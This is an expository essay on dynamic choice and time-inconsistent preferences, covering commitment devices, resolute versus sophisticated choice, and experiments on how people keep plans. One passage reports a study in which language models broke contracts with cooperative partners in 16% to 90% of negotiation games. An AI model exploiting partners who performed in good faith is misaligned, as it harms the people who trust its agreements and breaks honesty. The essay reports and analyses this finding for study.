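Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* discusses Hammond's example of a potential addict. The person would most like to take a drug for a while and stop before it does harm. Their second choice is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. But once they have started, they will prefer to continue. A naive chooser starts, planning to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser predicts that they would not stop, so they rule out that plan and get their second choice by never starting.

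Foresight alone does not change what the agent choosing between 100 and 150 gets. The agent predicts that it will take the 100 on day 10, so it rules out the plan to wait and is left with only the 100. Collins makes the same point in *Sophisticated present bias* about a choice between $100 in one week and $110 in two. Naive and sophisticated people both end up with the $100, but only the sophisticated people expected to.

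### What a commitment is worth

A device for binding oneself adds a branch to the tree:

```
day 0                       day 10
□─── bind ───────────────── 150 on day 12
│
└─── do not bind ───── □─── take 100
                       │
                       └─── wait ─── 150 on day 12
```

On day 0, the larger reward is worth about 11.5 to the agent, and the smaller one, which it will get if it doesn't bind itself, is worth about 9.1. It would therefore give up as much as 2.4 units of present value for a device that secures the larger reward. If it could pay out of the reward on day 12, it would give up to about 32 of the 150. A naive agent with the same preferences would pay nothing, because it expects to wait for the larger reward anyway.

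The device is worth 2.4 to the agent on day 0 and still about 2.4 on day 4. The agent has to buy it before day 7, by which time its value has fallen to zero because the two rewards look equally good. After that, the agent would pay to be free of the device, up to 12.5 on day 9 and 50 on day 10. The device must therefore bind an agent willing to pay far more to escape it than it was originally worth. Someone who sells commitments could also profit by selling releases, so a sophisticated agent will want the device controlled by someone it cannot pay off.

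*Anticipating preference reversals* (Le Yaouanq, 2015) uses demand for commitment to measure foresight. Suppose someone will later choose between a healthy dish and a tempting one, and now wants to choose the healthy dish. They can keep the choice open or accept a lottery that will serve the healthy dish with a fixed probability, whatever they want at the time. If they would actually choose the healthy dish 40% of the time, they should accept any lottery that serves it more often than that. If they expect to choose it 70% of the time, they will wrongly refuse lotteries between 40% and 70%, and the width of that range measures how naive they are.

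The amount people will pay for commitment is not always a reliable guide to what they expect to do. Someone may want a tempting dish off the menu even though they would resist it, because resisting takes effort. Others may refuse to commit because they are not yet sure what will be best. Le Yaouanq points out that the first person can look too pessimistic about their own behaviour, and that the others' refusal to commit can be mistaken for naivety.

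### When foresight makes things worse

A sophisticated chooser can do worse than a naive one. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) studied people who must do something exactly once and who give extra weight to the present. They found that the effect of foresight depends on whether the act brings an immediate cost or an immediate reward.

Foresight helps when costs are immediate. Suppose a repair costs 10 in the first week and 5% more each week after that, and must be done by week 20. The owner gives the current week's costs a weight of 1 and all later costs a weight of 0.9. Waiting one week always looks worthwhile, because 0.9 × 1.05 is less than 1. A naive owner therefore puts the repair off every week until the deadline, when it costs about 25. A sophisticated owner knows that one delay may lead to another. They will accept a delay of two weeks but not three, since 0.9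 × 1.05³ is more than 1. Working back from the deadline, they find they will do the repair in week 2, for 10.5.

The same foresight can be disastrous when rewards are immediate. Suppose someone must drink a bottle of wine within 20 years. It is worth 100 in the first year and improves by 10% a year, reaching about 612 in year 20. They give the current year full weight and every later year a weight of 0.9.

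In year 19, drinking the wine would be worth 556 and waiting would be worth 0.9 × 612, or about 550, so a sophisticated person would drink it. Knowing this in year 18, they would compare drinking it then, worth 505, with waiting a year, worth 0.9 × 556, or about 500, and would drink it in year 18 instead. The same reasoning applies in every earlier year. In the first year, drinking is worth 100 and waiting until the second is worth 99, so a sophisticated person opens the bottle immediately. A naive person keeps expecting to wait until year 20 but drinks the wine in year 19, when it is worth 556.

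The sophisticated person dislikes this result. In the first year, they value drinking the wine in year 20 at 550, more than five times the value of drinking it immediately. In year 19, they would be slightly too impatient to wait another year, but would presumably still prefer waiting to having drunk the wine 18 years earlier. Their earlier and later selves both prefer the original plan to the outcome, but the person cannot carry it out because they would drink the wine in year 19. In the first year, they would pay up to 450 for a cellar that stayed locked until year 20, even though in year 19 they would value drinking immediately at only 1 more than waiting.

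The toxin puzzle has the same feature, since in both the evening and the afternoon the person would rather drink the toxin and have the million than get nothing.

### Who saves more

Foresight can also affect saving in either direction. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, compared naive and sophisticated people with the same preferences who spread a fixed stock of wealth over their lives. They allowed any pattern of discounting and found that it doesn't affect which type saves more. That depends on θ, which measures how strongly a person resists shifting consumption between periods. Consuming c in a period gives utility c^(1 − θ)/(1 − θ), or log c if θ = 1.

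Strotz's model gave an example with θ = 1, in which a consumer with the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 divided 110 units over three days. The same calculation for other values of θ gives this consumption on the first day:

| θ | Naive consumer | Sophisticated consumer |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

Sophisticated people save more than naive ones if θ is above 1, and less if it is below 1. The economist Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that the two types behave identically when θ = 1.

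One way to understand the result is to compare the consumer's bias to a tax on savings. The sophisticated consumer knows they will later divide their savings in a way they now consider wrong, so each unit saved is worth slightly less to them. A tax on savings gives people a reason to save less, because saving brings a smaller return, and a reason to save more, because they will otherwise be poorer later. The second reason is stronger when θ is above 1, and the two balance exactly when θ = 1. The direction of the bias does not matter, because dividing the savings wrongly in either direction acts like a tax.

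The differences in the table are small, but they can add up over a lifetime. When θ = 2 in a model that Groneck and colleagues fitted to realistic values, the sophisticated person consumes 0.8% less than the naive one at the start and 1.4% more at the end. When θ = 0.5, the differences are very large. Estimates of θ in economics run from about 0.5 to 2, so it is hard to say whether a campaign to make people aware of their own inconsistency would raise or lower saving.

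The result also depends on people spending a fixed proportion of their wealth at each age, however much they have. It can fail if they face borrowing limits or uncertain income late in life. The amount a person saves may then affect the proportion they later spend, which gives a sophisticated saver a way to influence their later choices.

### Knowing when to stop

The wine is an example of a stopping problem, in which an agent decides when to do something once. Other examples are quitting smoking and selling a share. In *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, Jin and Yang (2026) question whether working backwards gives the right answer to such problems.

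In one of their examples, an agent can stop at any time from 0 to 5. At time 0 it gives these values to the options:

| Stopping time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at time 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At times 1, 2 and 3, the agent will want to stop as late as possible. From time 4 onwards, it will want to stop as soon as possible. Working backwards, it predicts that if it does not stop now, it will continue until time 4. Stopping then is worth only 2, so it stops immediately and gets 4. Stopping at time 1 would be worth 5, but the agent knows it would not stop then.

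Jin and Yang propose a different rule. The agent should stop only if stopping now is better than every later option, up to a limit set by further reasoning about its future choices, which is time 4 in the example. Stopping at time 1 is better than stopping at time 0, so the agent waits. It then continues until time 4 and gets an outcome it valued at 2. The rule seems to give bad advice here, because it tells the agent to wait for an option it will not take.

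Jin and Yang defend their rule by showing that an agent who follows it never stops earlier when the deadline is extended. An agent that works backwards can. In another example, such an agent stops at time 2 if the deadline is time 4, but at time 1 if the deadline is time 5. With the later deadline, the agent at time 2 would continue to the end, so the agent at time 1 stops to prevent this. That behaviour seems reasonable, since an extra option can be bad for someone who expects to misuse it, which is why people pay to have options removed.

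The rule is more useful when there is no last choice to start from, because time is continuous or the problem has no deadline. The agent finds the first time it would stop if it ignored its future changes of preference, treats that time as a new deadline, and repeats the process. Jin and Yang prove that, under some technical conditions, these deadlines approach the solution for a large class of discount functions, including hyperbolic ones. The earlier objection does not arise in those cases, because at every moment before the solution the agent prefers stopping at the solution to stopping sooner.

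### A CDT agent that can rewrite itself

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem if offered the chance before the prediction. If it could rewrite its own decision procedure, it could make this commitment without an offer. A CDT agent able to replace its procedure with any other would rank the replacements by what installing each would cause.

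If a predictor who is right 99% of the time examines the agent on Tuesday, the new procedure will influence her prediction, so the agent installs one-boxing for the same reason it would have accepted the commitment. But if the predictor examined the agent on Sunday, the rewrite cannot change what she put in the opaque box. One-boxing would only give up the $1,000 in the other box, so the agent installs two-boxing. It also installs two-boxing for a predictor who looks only at facts the rewrite doesn't change, such as where the agent came from.

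In general, the agent installs one-boxing if doing so would cause the probability that the opaque box is full to rise by more than 0.1 percentage points, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 is $1,000. If the predictor made her prediction on Sunday and could foresee what the agent would install on Monday, the rewrite would be strong evidence about her prediction but could not change it. The agent would therefore still install two-boxing and would probably find the opaque box empty.

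The new procedure therefore treats two problems differently depending on when the prediction was made, even if the boxes, the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy are the same. After Monday, the agent no longer reverses its decisions about predictions that depend on the rewrite, because it has stopped asking what its act can affect at the time of acting. It still fails the commitment test for predictions made before Monday, because it takes both boxes even though it would have accepted a commitment to one-boxing if someone had offered it early enough. Monday is the only date that could matter to a CDT agent, though it looks arbitrary from outside, because the rewrite cannot influence predictions made earlier.

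The limitation lowers the agent's payoff when it meets a copy of itself. Suppose the payoffs are those of Dorothea and her twin, so that each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If someone makes the copy after Monday, the rewrite determines what both will do, so the agent installs cooperation and each gets 3. If someone made the copy on Sunday, the agent regards the copy's behaviour as beyond its influence and installs defection. If the copy can also rewrite itself, it reasons the same way, and each gets 2 even though both could have installed any procedure they liked.

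## Resolute choice: keeping to a plan because it was adopted

A person who could carry out the plan unaided would not need a rope, penalty or locked cellar to enforce it. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that such a person can be fully rational. A resolute chooser foresees that their preferences will change and carries out the best plan anyway.

### McClennen's cooperating selves

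McClennen thinks of a person at different times as a series of selves who can cooperate. In sophisticated choice, the earlier self plans around what the later selves will do, whereas in resolute choice the later selves act on what the earlier self decided.

Lotito sets out the conditions that McClennen used to compare the three kinds of chooser. One is that agents should make the same choices whether they choose step by step or pick a whole plan at once for a machine to carry out. Sophisticated choosers violate this condition. In the common-ratio case, they would pick the gamble if the machine carried out the plan, but they refuse to plan on gambling if they must choose again at the square. Naive choosers violate dynamic consistency instead, and resolute choosers violate separability.

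McClennen's version of the common-ratio tree adds a way out before the first draw. On the sums used earlier, an agent who leaves at that point gets a 25% chance of 3,001 and otherwise 1, which is slightly better than playing safe. The same value and weighting functions as before give these results:

| Chooser | What they do | Prospect at the start | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Stays in to gamble, then takes the 3,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 333.7 |
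| Sophisticated | Leaves before the first draw | 25% chance of 3,001, otherwise 1 | 334.5 |
| Resolute | Stays in and gambles | 20% chance of 4,000 | 385.5 |

The naive chooser could have had 1 more at the same odds by leaving. The sophisticated chooser avoids that mistake but misses the best plan. The resolute chooser carries out the best plan. To do so, they turn down a certain 3,000 at the square, which they would have accepted if they had faced the same choice without a prior plan.

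In the discounting example, a resolute chooser decides on day 0 to wait for the 150 on day 12, and on day 10 turns down the 100. If a binding device that takes 10 out of the 150 were available, a sophisticated chooser would buy it on day 0 to get the same result, since they would pay up to about 32. Resoluteness saves the 10, which makes the agent better off from the perspective of both day 0 and day 10. On day 10 the agent would rather have the 100 than either later amount, but they still value 150 on day 12 at 50 and 140 at only about 47.

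Without a device, the selves have less reason to cooperate. The sophisticated chooser takes the 100, and the self who gets it on day 10 is content. By that self's standards, being resolute would be worse by 50. McClennen was aware of this difficulty. Verbeek reports in *Justifying Rational Choice* that McClennen claimed resolute choice is superior only when the earlier and later selves can agree about which outcome is best. The sophisticated wine drinker comes closer to such agreement, because in both the first year and year 19 the drinker would rather keep the bottle until year 20 than open it immediately.

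### Overriding a preference or having a different one

Resoluteness can mean two things. The first is the ability to commit oneself internally. When the time comes to act, the agent has come to prefer the other act but does the planned one anyway. How often people can do this is partly a question for psychology.

The second is sensitivity to the path already taken. McClennen distinguished between judging the options at a choice point as parts of the plans compared at the outset and judging them as a new problem. An agent who judges them as parts of those plans may prefer the planned act when the time comes, and so have no contrary preference to override. Machina's agent, who still takes a risk into account after escaping it, is resolute in this sense.

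Lotito's account of McClennen contains both ideas, sensitivity to the path and the power to commit. The resolute chooser intentionally does something they "disprefer", but only in the sense that they would rank it lower in a fresh problem. Sensitivity to the path seems the more natural interpretation of the common-ratio case, where the agent can regard the gamble as one part of a prospect they chose as a whole. The power to commit fits the discounting case better. On day 10 the 100 looks better because it is near, and remembering the plan does not change how near it is.

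If resolute choice means overriding a preference, the agent needs a reason to act against what they now want most. If it means having preferences that depend on the path, the agent needs a reason to care about the path, and having once made a plan may not seem a good enough one.

### Asking less of the later selves

Jaffray compares full resoluteness to a dictatorship of the first self and doubts that the later selves would accept it. Full resoluteness is also impractical in a large decision tree, since the first self has to compare every complete plan. Jaffray looks for forms of cooperation that demand less of the later selves and keep most of the convenience of working backwards.

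He begins with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes betting at unknown odds. A coin is tossed, and the agent then bets on the colour of a ball, choosing between red and black after heads and between red and yellow after tails. Any winning bet pays 100. A bet on black or yellow also pays a small bonus, say 2, whether or not it wins. Before the toss, the agent can also sign a contract that places a bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails, but with a bonus of only 1.

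Before the toss, the plan to bet on black after heads and yellow after tails has exactly a one in three chance of winning, however the 60 balls are divided, because the coin is equally likely to select either colour. With the bonus, the plan is worth about 35.3. Once the coin has landed, the agent faces a single colour at unknown odds and would rather bet on red. A sophisticated chooser foresees this, values waiting at 33.3, and signs the contract, which is worth 34.3. Whatever happens, the contract pays 1 less than the plan they thought they could not carry out.

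Decision theorists call a plan dominated if another available plan never pays less and sometimes pays more. Jaffray supposes that the selves can at least agree to avoid dominated plans. In what he calls justifiable choice, each self's only promise is to take steps that belong to at least one undominated plan. The agent removes all other steps from the tree and works backwards through the rest. To find undominated plans, the agent assigns probabilities to the events, works out which plan has the highest expected gain, and repeats this with other probabilities. In the urn case the agent can no longer sign the contract, so they wait for the toss and bet on red. They do not get the plan worth 35.3, but they no longer lose money needlessly.

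This promise also protects the agent from paying to avoid information, and from trades that return them to where they started with less money. It does not always prevent the agent from following a dominated plan, because each step may belong to some undominated plan while the steps together form a dominated one. Jaffray therefore proposes a stronger procedure, which passes whole plans back through the tree. A later self picks the continuation it likes best among undominated plans and passes back the complete plan that contains it. The self before it compares the complete plans it receives, and this repeats back to the first self, whose chosen plan is undominated.

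Under resolute choice, a person's later selves must sometimes follow a recommendation they would not have chosen. Jaffray argues that these successive selves are well placed to cooperate, since they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. He accepts that sophisticated choice has the advantage of not needing this cooperation.

### Gauthier's test for keeping a plan

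David Gauthier, like McClennen, thought that rational people deliberate in whatever way best serves their concerns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from always choosing the act that best serves those concerns. Anyone known to always choose acts this way gets nothing from the billionaire in the toxin puzzle.

In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier gave a two-part test for following a plan. An agent should adopt a plan if they can reasonably expect to do better by adopting it and carrying it out than by adopting any alternative. At each later point, they should continue if they can reasonably expect to do better by continuing than they would have done if they had never adopted it. They do not have to ask whether some other act would now be even better.

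Suppose again that a day of illness is as bad as losing 1,000. A person who has won the million and drinks the toxin is 999,000 better off than if they had never planned to drink it, so on Gauthier's test they should drink. Pouring it away would leave them another 1,000 better off, but the test does not use that comparison. Since the person can foresee at midnight that they will drink, they can form the intention. If the money does not arrive, drinking would leave them worse off than if they had never adopted the plan, so they may abandon it.

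The second part of the test gives these answers in the earlier cases:

| Case | Carrying out the plan | Never having adopted it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin, after the money arrives | 999,000 | 0 | Drink |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | −1,000 | −1,000,000 | Pay |
| Alice, after Bob steals | −30 | −10 | Let it go |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | −100 | 0 | Refuse |

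Gauthier can therefore explain why it might be reasonable to keep to a plan, but only for plans that have worked. A promise works by getting someone else to act first, and the person who made it then acts in return for a benefit they have already received. A threat that works never has to be carried out. If it fails, the person who made it has already suffered a loss, and carrying it out makes them worse off still. Gauthier had earlier defended carrying out a failed threat if it had been rational to make it, but he withdrew that defence with his 1994 test.

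The change leaves Alice worse off. Suppose Bob would steal only 10% of the time if she were sure to carry out her threat. A policy of following through would then be worth −3 to her, compared with −10 if she made no threat. But under Gauthier's test she would let a theft go, and Bob can work this out, so he steals. Alice would still accept a device that forced her to follow through if someone offered it early enough, so she fails the commitment test. An agent who follows updateless decision theory makes no exception for plans that have failed, and would pay in counterfactual mugging.

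The test is also less useful against temptation. On day 10, the impatient agent values the 150 at 50, and without the plan they would have taken the 100. If they apply the test with their current preferences, they should abandon the plan. The test supports keeping the plan only if they use their preferences from day 0, and Gauthier's comparison gives no reason why those should take priority.

### A theorem about keeping contracts

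Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, give a more general argument for keeping agreements. In their simplest model, a partner decides whether to accept a contract and, if she accepts, performs her side of it. The agent then either complies or exploits her. The agent is resolute, so they choose between these two plans before the partner decides and then do what they planned. The theorem has three conditions:

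- Both parties prefer mutual compliance to no contract.
- The partner would rather have no contract than be a victim of exploitation.
- The partner knows which plan the agent has adopted.

Suppose the agent and the partner each get 3 if both comply with a contract and 0 if there is no contract. If the agent breaks the contract after the partner accepts, the agent gets 5 and the partner gets −2. The partner refuses if the agent plans to break the contract, so the agent gets 0. She accepts if the agent plans to comply, so the agent gets 3. Complying is therefore the best plan, even though the agent would get 5 by breaking the contract once she has accepted.

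The result depends heavily on the second condition. If the agent planned milder cheating that gave them 4 and left the partner with 1, the partner would still accept, because 1 is better than nothing. The resolute agent would then do best by planning to cheat. Sajja and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

They also consider a partner who may cheat. The resolute agent's best plan is to comply if the partner does and to retaliate if she does not, provided that retaliation would leave her worse off than complying. This is a weak deterrent near the end of a contract. If a customer withholds the last payment after receiving every delivery, the supplier has nothing left to withhold. A supplier who foresees this can refuse to sign, but has reason to do so only if the missing payment would make the whole contract worse than no deal. Neither retaliation nor refusing to sign prevents a small breach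 at the end, so the parties may still need penalties, reputations or the prospect of future business.

The third condition is easier to relax. If the partner has probability r of detecting a plan to exploit her and otherwise accepts, that plan is worth 5 × (1 − r) on the figures above. Complying is better if r is more than 0.4 and she always recognises an honest plan. Sajja and colleagues suggest that she might judge from the agent's past conduct, or by simulation if both parties are AI systems.

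Their theorem is part of a study of whether language models can negotiate and keep contracts. The models broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. These results do not count against the theorem, because the partners could not see the models' plans and the models may not have been resolute. The theorem shows what an agent gains if it is assumed to keep a contract after the other side has performed, but it does not show that keeping the contract at that point is rational.

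### Regret, and declining to reconsider

Michael Bratman argues that plans help people pursue complicated aims and work with others, and that people would lose much of this benefit if they reopened every plan whenever their preferences changed. He concludes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that people are under a general rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as there is no problem with it. If Abraham kept to his plan in this way, he would go on once he had set out, and so would avoid the one outcome that is clearly worse than another he could have had.

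Temptation is harder, because the agent now prefers to abandon the plan. Bratman adds that planners should consider how they will view the decision when the plan is complete, or at suitable stages along the way if it has no end. Other things being equal, they should not change the plan in a way they will regret. The self-torturer will regret it if he keeps moving up, so he should stop where he planned to. The impatient agent who waits will have 150 on day 12, and will presumably be glad not to have settled for 100.

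The same condition counts against drinking the toxin. By evening, a person who drank it is ill and has a million dollars. They are glad they formed the intention, but they wish they had poured the toxin away, because they already had the money before they drank. Bratman and Gauthier disagree because Gauthier compares drinking with never having adopted the plan, while Bratman compares it with dropping the plan that afternoon. On Bratman's view, a clear-headed person can foresee at midnight that they should not drink, so they cannot form the intention and do not get the million.

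Most philosophers who discuss these cases agree that the self-torturer should stop, but they disagree about whether anyone should drink the toxin. Those who find drinking it absurd take this as evidence against Gauthier and McClennen. Gauthier's side can reply that people who find it absurd don't get the money. Bratman can answer, as Parfit did about the hitchhiker, that people may benefit from being disposed to act irrationally, but this does not make the act rational.

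Bratman allows that regret is sometimes misguided, so a planner who uses his condition needs some way to tell when to trust regret. The condition also doesn't clearly settle the common-ratio case, because a resolute gambler will be glad to have gambled if they win 4,000 but will wish they had taken the 3,000 if they get nothing.

Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), puts more weight on whether people reconsider at all. He uses "resolution" for an intention someone forms to withstand desires they expect to have later. Temptation can change what people judge best as well as what they want, so a person who reconsiders while tempted may sincerely conclude that they should give in. A resolution helps prevent that reconsideration. On Holton's account, a habit of not reconsidering can be rational, and someone with that habit may keep a resolution without ever acting against a considered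 judgment. For example, they get up at six because they decided to, without reconsidering whether to stay in bed.

This account is probably closer to how people keep resolutions than one in which an old plan has to overpower a new preference. It is less helpful for a sleeper who has already reconsidered and concluded that staying in bed is better. It is also hard to apply to the toxin case. Someone might drink the toxin without reconsidering, but at midnight they would have to expect to spend the whole morning, with the million already in the bank, without asking themselves why they should drink it.

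### Resisting temptation without relying on a plan

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are as important as Bratman and McClennen suppose. They point out that many goals are vague. Writing a good book, for example, takes many hours of work, but no single hour is essential, and in most of those hours the writer would rather do something else. A writer who always did what was best at the moment would therefore never finish.

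Their solution is that a reasonable goal permits people to do something other than what would be best at the moment, and requires them to do so often enough. One of their examples is a person who takes a break from an important memo to look at websites. One more second online will never prevent the person from finishing, but they have to stop at some point. They don't need to stop at a time they fixed beforehand, as long as they stop soon enough to finish. For the same reason, the self-torturer can stop at setting 15 without having decided on it in advance.

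This account suits goals that people advance by many small steps. It does not help the agent who must choose once between 100 on day 10 and 150 on day 12, since that one choice settles the result, and it does not give anyone a reason to drink the toxin.

Johanna Thoma makes a more general criticism in "Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality" (2018). She considers the arguments that successive selves should cooperate and that people should deliberate in whichever way serves them best. She argues that both fail if the agent's preferences at the time of acting are the ultimate standard for what serves the agent. If the standard is something deeper, such as the agent's underlying desires, the arguments either fail or are unnecessary. Suppose that the impatient agent's deeper desires favour the 150. Taking the 100 on day 10 is then a mistake whether or not the agent ever planned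 to wait, so the plan does not explain why it is a mistake.

### Why a past decision should count

Thoma's criticism is related to an older objection to resolute choice. If an act other than the planned one is now better by the agent's own standards, and the agent has learned nothing unexpected, it is hard to see why an earlier decision should count against that act. Defenders of time-slice rationality think an earlier decision cannot count against it, because they hold that only an agent's present attitudes bear on what the agent should do now.

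McClennen and Gauthier reply pragmatically that people who give weight to their past decisions do better. A resolute potential addict, for example, takes the drug for a while and then stops, which is the outcome they most wanted. They argue that if the purpose of rational choice is to achieve one's aims, the most successful way of choosing must be the rational one.

Verbeek thinks this reply gives success too large a role. He first considers an objection by the philosopher David Velleman, who holds that finding the correct way to choose means finding out what is true. Velleman argues that adopting a way of choosing because it brings success already assumes a standard of rational choice, which is what is in dispute. Verbeek agrees with much of this, but notes that it will not persuade a pragmatist, who denies that truth is the issue. The toxin puzzle illustrates the disagreement, because resoluteness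 wins the money there through its effect on the billionaire's scanner, while drinking the toxin achieves nothing. To a critic, this looks like recommending a belief because it is profitable to hold.

Gauthier replied that action differs from belief in this respect. A person living under Stalin might see that their life would go better if they believed everything the Communist Party claimed, and also see that the evidence was against those claims. But nobody who sees, when acting, that an act will make their life go better can still think it rational to use a procedure for achieving success that rules the act out.

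Verbeek answers that this compares the wrong things. Belief aims at truth, as action aims at success, so the question is whether a person could recognise that a belief is true while rejecting it by a method aimed at truth. He argues that they could not, so the parallel holds. A good method for forming beliefs sometimes leads to false ones, and a rational way of choosing may sometimes lead to failure. On his view, people need a justified belief that their way of choosing will not fail in the circumstances, but success does not prove that it was rational. This weakens the pragmatic argument for drinking the toxin, but it also makes it harder to dismiss the resolute drinker merely because they end up with an avoidable illness.

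Verbeek also objects that it may be unclear what counts as doing better. He imagines an agent who can take B immediately or go on to choose between A and C. The agent likes A best but will prefer C to A once B is gone. Someone who recommends holding out for A assumes that the first ranking is right. Verbeek gives three examples with this pattern and recommends a different way of choosing in each.

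In the first example, the agent tries to keep their largest possible regret as small as possible. The three options pay these amounts, depending on which of three events occurs:

| | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 |

With all three options open, the largest possible regret is $8 for A, $9 for B and $10 for C. If the agent turns down B and then compares only A and C, the largest possible regret is $8 for A and $6 for C, so C looks better. Verbeek recommends resoluteness here, because people regret what they could have had, and this agent could have had B. The agent should therefore keep counting B after turning it down, as in the exam case, where a student who still considers the plans they gave up does not reverse their decision.

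The second example is the potential addict, for whom Verbeek recommends sophistication, because a person who has started will probably lack the willpower to stop and because most addicts wish they were not addicted. According to the pragmatic reply, this person would get the best outcome if they could be resolute, but addiction makes it doubtful that they could.

The third case, which Verbeek takes from Gauthier, is a boy called Mark who thinks girls are "yucky". He has noticed that slightly older boys change their minds, and expects to do the same. He could enrol in an all-male military boarding school, which he would hate, or resolve to keep away from girls whatever he comes to feel. Verbeek thinks he should do neither and let the change happen. Mark's present preference is poorly informed, and his later one will be part of growing up. Verbeek calls letting the change happen myopic choice,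 although Mark, unlike a naive chooser, sees it coming.

The impatient agent and Mark both expect to want something later that they reject now, and each could resist the change. Most people would advise the agent to wait for the 150 and advise Mark not to bother resisting. The difference has to lie in some reason to trust the earlier judgment more than the later one, such as evidence that the later preference will be brief or that the agent will regret acting on it. Having a plan cannot explain the difference, since Mark could easily make one too.

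## What people do when a plan and a later preference conflict

Economists have run experiments on how people handle a conflict between a plan and a later preference. Such conflicts are hard to detect because someone who follows their plan may be resolute or may have consistent preferences. In the common-ratio case, a person who gambles at the square may be overcoming a wish to take the 3,000, or may be an expected-utility maximiser who never had that wish. Experimenters therefore have to measure people's preferences separately from what they do when choices come in sequence.

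Hey and Lotito (2007) explain in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* why asking people for their plans does not work well. If nothing depends on the answer, people have no reason to answer honestly, and the question may prompt them to plan when they otherwise would not have. If the experimenter holds them to the answer, there is no later choice to observe. A single departure from a plan may also be a mistake, since people who face the same question twice in an experiment give different answers roughly 25% to 35% of the time.

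### Bids for a decision tree

Hey and Lotito studied 50 students at the University of York, using McClennen's version of the common-ratio tree. In one set of payoffs, a student who left before the first draw had a 25% chance of £31 and otherwise got £1. A student who stayed in had a 25% chance of reaching a choice between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50. Three related trees presented much the same prospects in simpler arrangements, to show what the student preferred when there was less need to plan. Two further sets of payoffs, one with a £150 prize, brought the total to twelve trees.

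Each student made choices in every tree and bid for the right to be paid what those choices earned. The students sat in groups of five and received £20 each. They had 15 minutes to study each set of four trees and could practise as often as they liked. At the end, one of them drew a tree at random, and the highest bidder for that tree paid the second-highest bid and received whatever their choices in it had earned. Under this rule, people do best to bid what the tree is worth to them. Hey and Lotito fixed the chance moves in the real round so that they could observe the later choices, a deception they admit to with some embarrassment.

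The bids help tell these three types of people apart because they depend on what people expect to do. With the value and weighting functions used earlier for the common-ratio case, a resolute person would bid about £10.85 for the tree with the way out. A naive person would bid the same but then take the £30. A sophisticated person would bid only about £8.65 and leave before the draw.

Hey and Lotito fitted a model of this kind to each student's choices and twelve bids, allowing for errors, and found which type made those answers most likely. They classified 25 students as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. The three types behave identically if they maximise expected utility, so the count is more informative for the 28 students whose preferences clearly departed from it. Of these, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated. The totals don't show how uncertain the individual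 classifications are. For one student, one version of the model gave probabilities of 63% for naive, 31% for sophisticated and 6% for resolute.

Economic models of saving usually assume that people with inconsistent preferences are sophisticated, but these results give that assumption little support. Hey and Lotito had also expected few resolute students, because resoluteness seems difficult. They suggest that the long study periods gave students time to work out a strategy and see that it was better to keep to it.

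### Dividing money in two steps

In a later experiment with a simpler task, *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Panaccione, 2009) gave each of 71 people in Rome, most of them students, €40 to divide between Left and Right. Chance then selected a side, and the person divided the money on that side between Left and Right again. Chance selected a side a second time, and the person kept only the money on that side. Everyone did this 27 times with different known probabilities and received the money from one problem chosen at random.

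Hey and Panaccione added a fourth type, the myopic person, who treats each division as though it were the last. The table gives each type's predicted choices, assuming a moderately cautious person who weights probabilities unevenly. The chance of Left is 60% at the first step. At the second step it is 80% if Left came up first, and 60% if Right did.

| Type | Euros on Left at first | Euros on Left again, if Left comes up |
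|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 20.00 | 13.80 |
| Naive | 28.88 | 19.93 |
| Sophisticated | 24.69 | 17.04 |
| Resolute | 28.88 | 23.32 |

Myopic, naive and sophisticated people all put 69% of the remaining money on Left at the second step, because they decide afresh. Resolute people put 81% on it, as planned. The second division therefore distinguishes resolute people from the rest, and the first helps to distinguish the other three types from one another.

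The best-fitting type was resolute for 39 of the 71 people (55%), sophisticated for 16, naive for 9 and myopic for 7. For about half of the 71, however, no type fitted significantly better than the rest. Some of these people may have maximised expected utility, and others may have used a rule of thumb. Someone who divides the money in proportion to the chances makes the same allocations as an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility, and so appears perfectly consistent without planning.

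The two experiments differ most in their share of naive people, who made up half of the students in York but only 13% of the people in Rome. It is not clear why. The long study periods in York cannot be the main reason for resoluteness, because people in Rome had to wait only 45 seconds before the first division and 15 before the second, and more of them were resolute. The resoluteness surprised Hey and Panaccione too, because their software presented the problem one step at a time and never showed the overall probabilities of the four final outcomes.

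A more likely explanation is that the plans in Rome were easier to keep. A resolute student in York had to turn down a guaranteed £30 for a gamble that might pay nothing, while a resolute person in Rome only had to leave a few more euros on one side. But the experiments also differed in the number of problems, the kind of data and the types on offer, so this is a guess.

### How many people are really resolute

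In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023) repeated the two-step task without telling participants the probabilities, so they had to estimate them from the proportions of two colours in a box of moving squares. This time the researchers classified expected-utility maximisers separately. Of 58 University of Bari students who were paid for one of their decisions, 57% were expected-utility maximisers, 36% were resolute, 5% were myopic and 2% were sophisticated. In a second group of 58, who made the same decisions for imaginary money, 67% were expected-utility maximisers and 24% were resolute.

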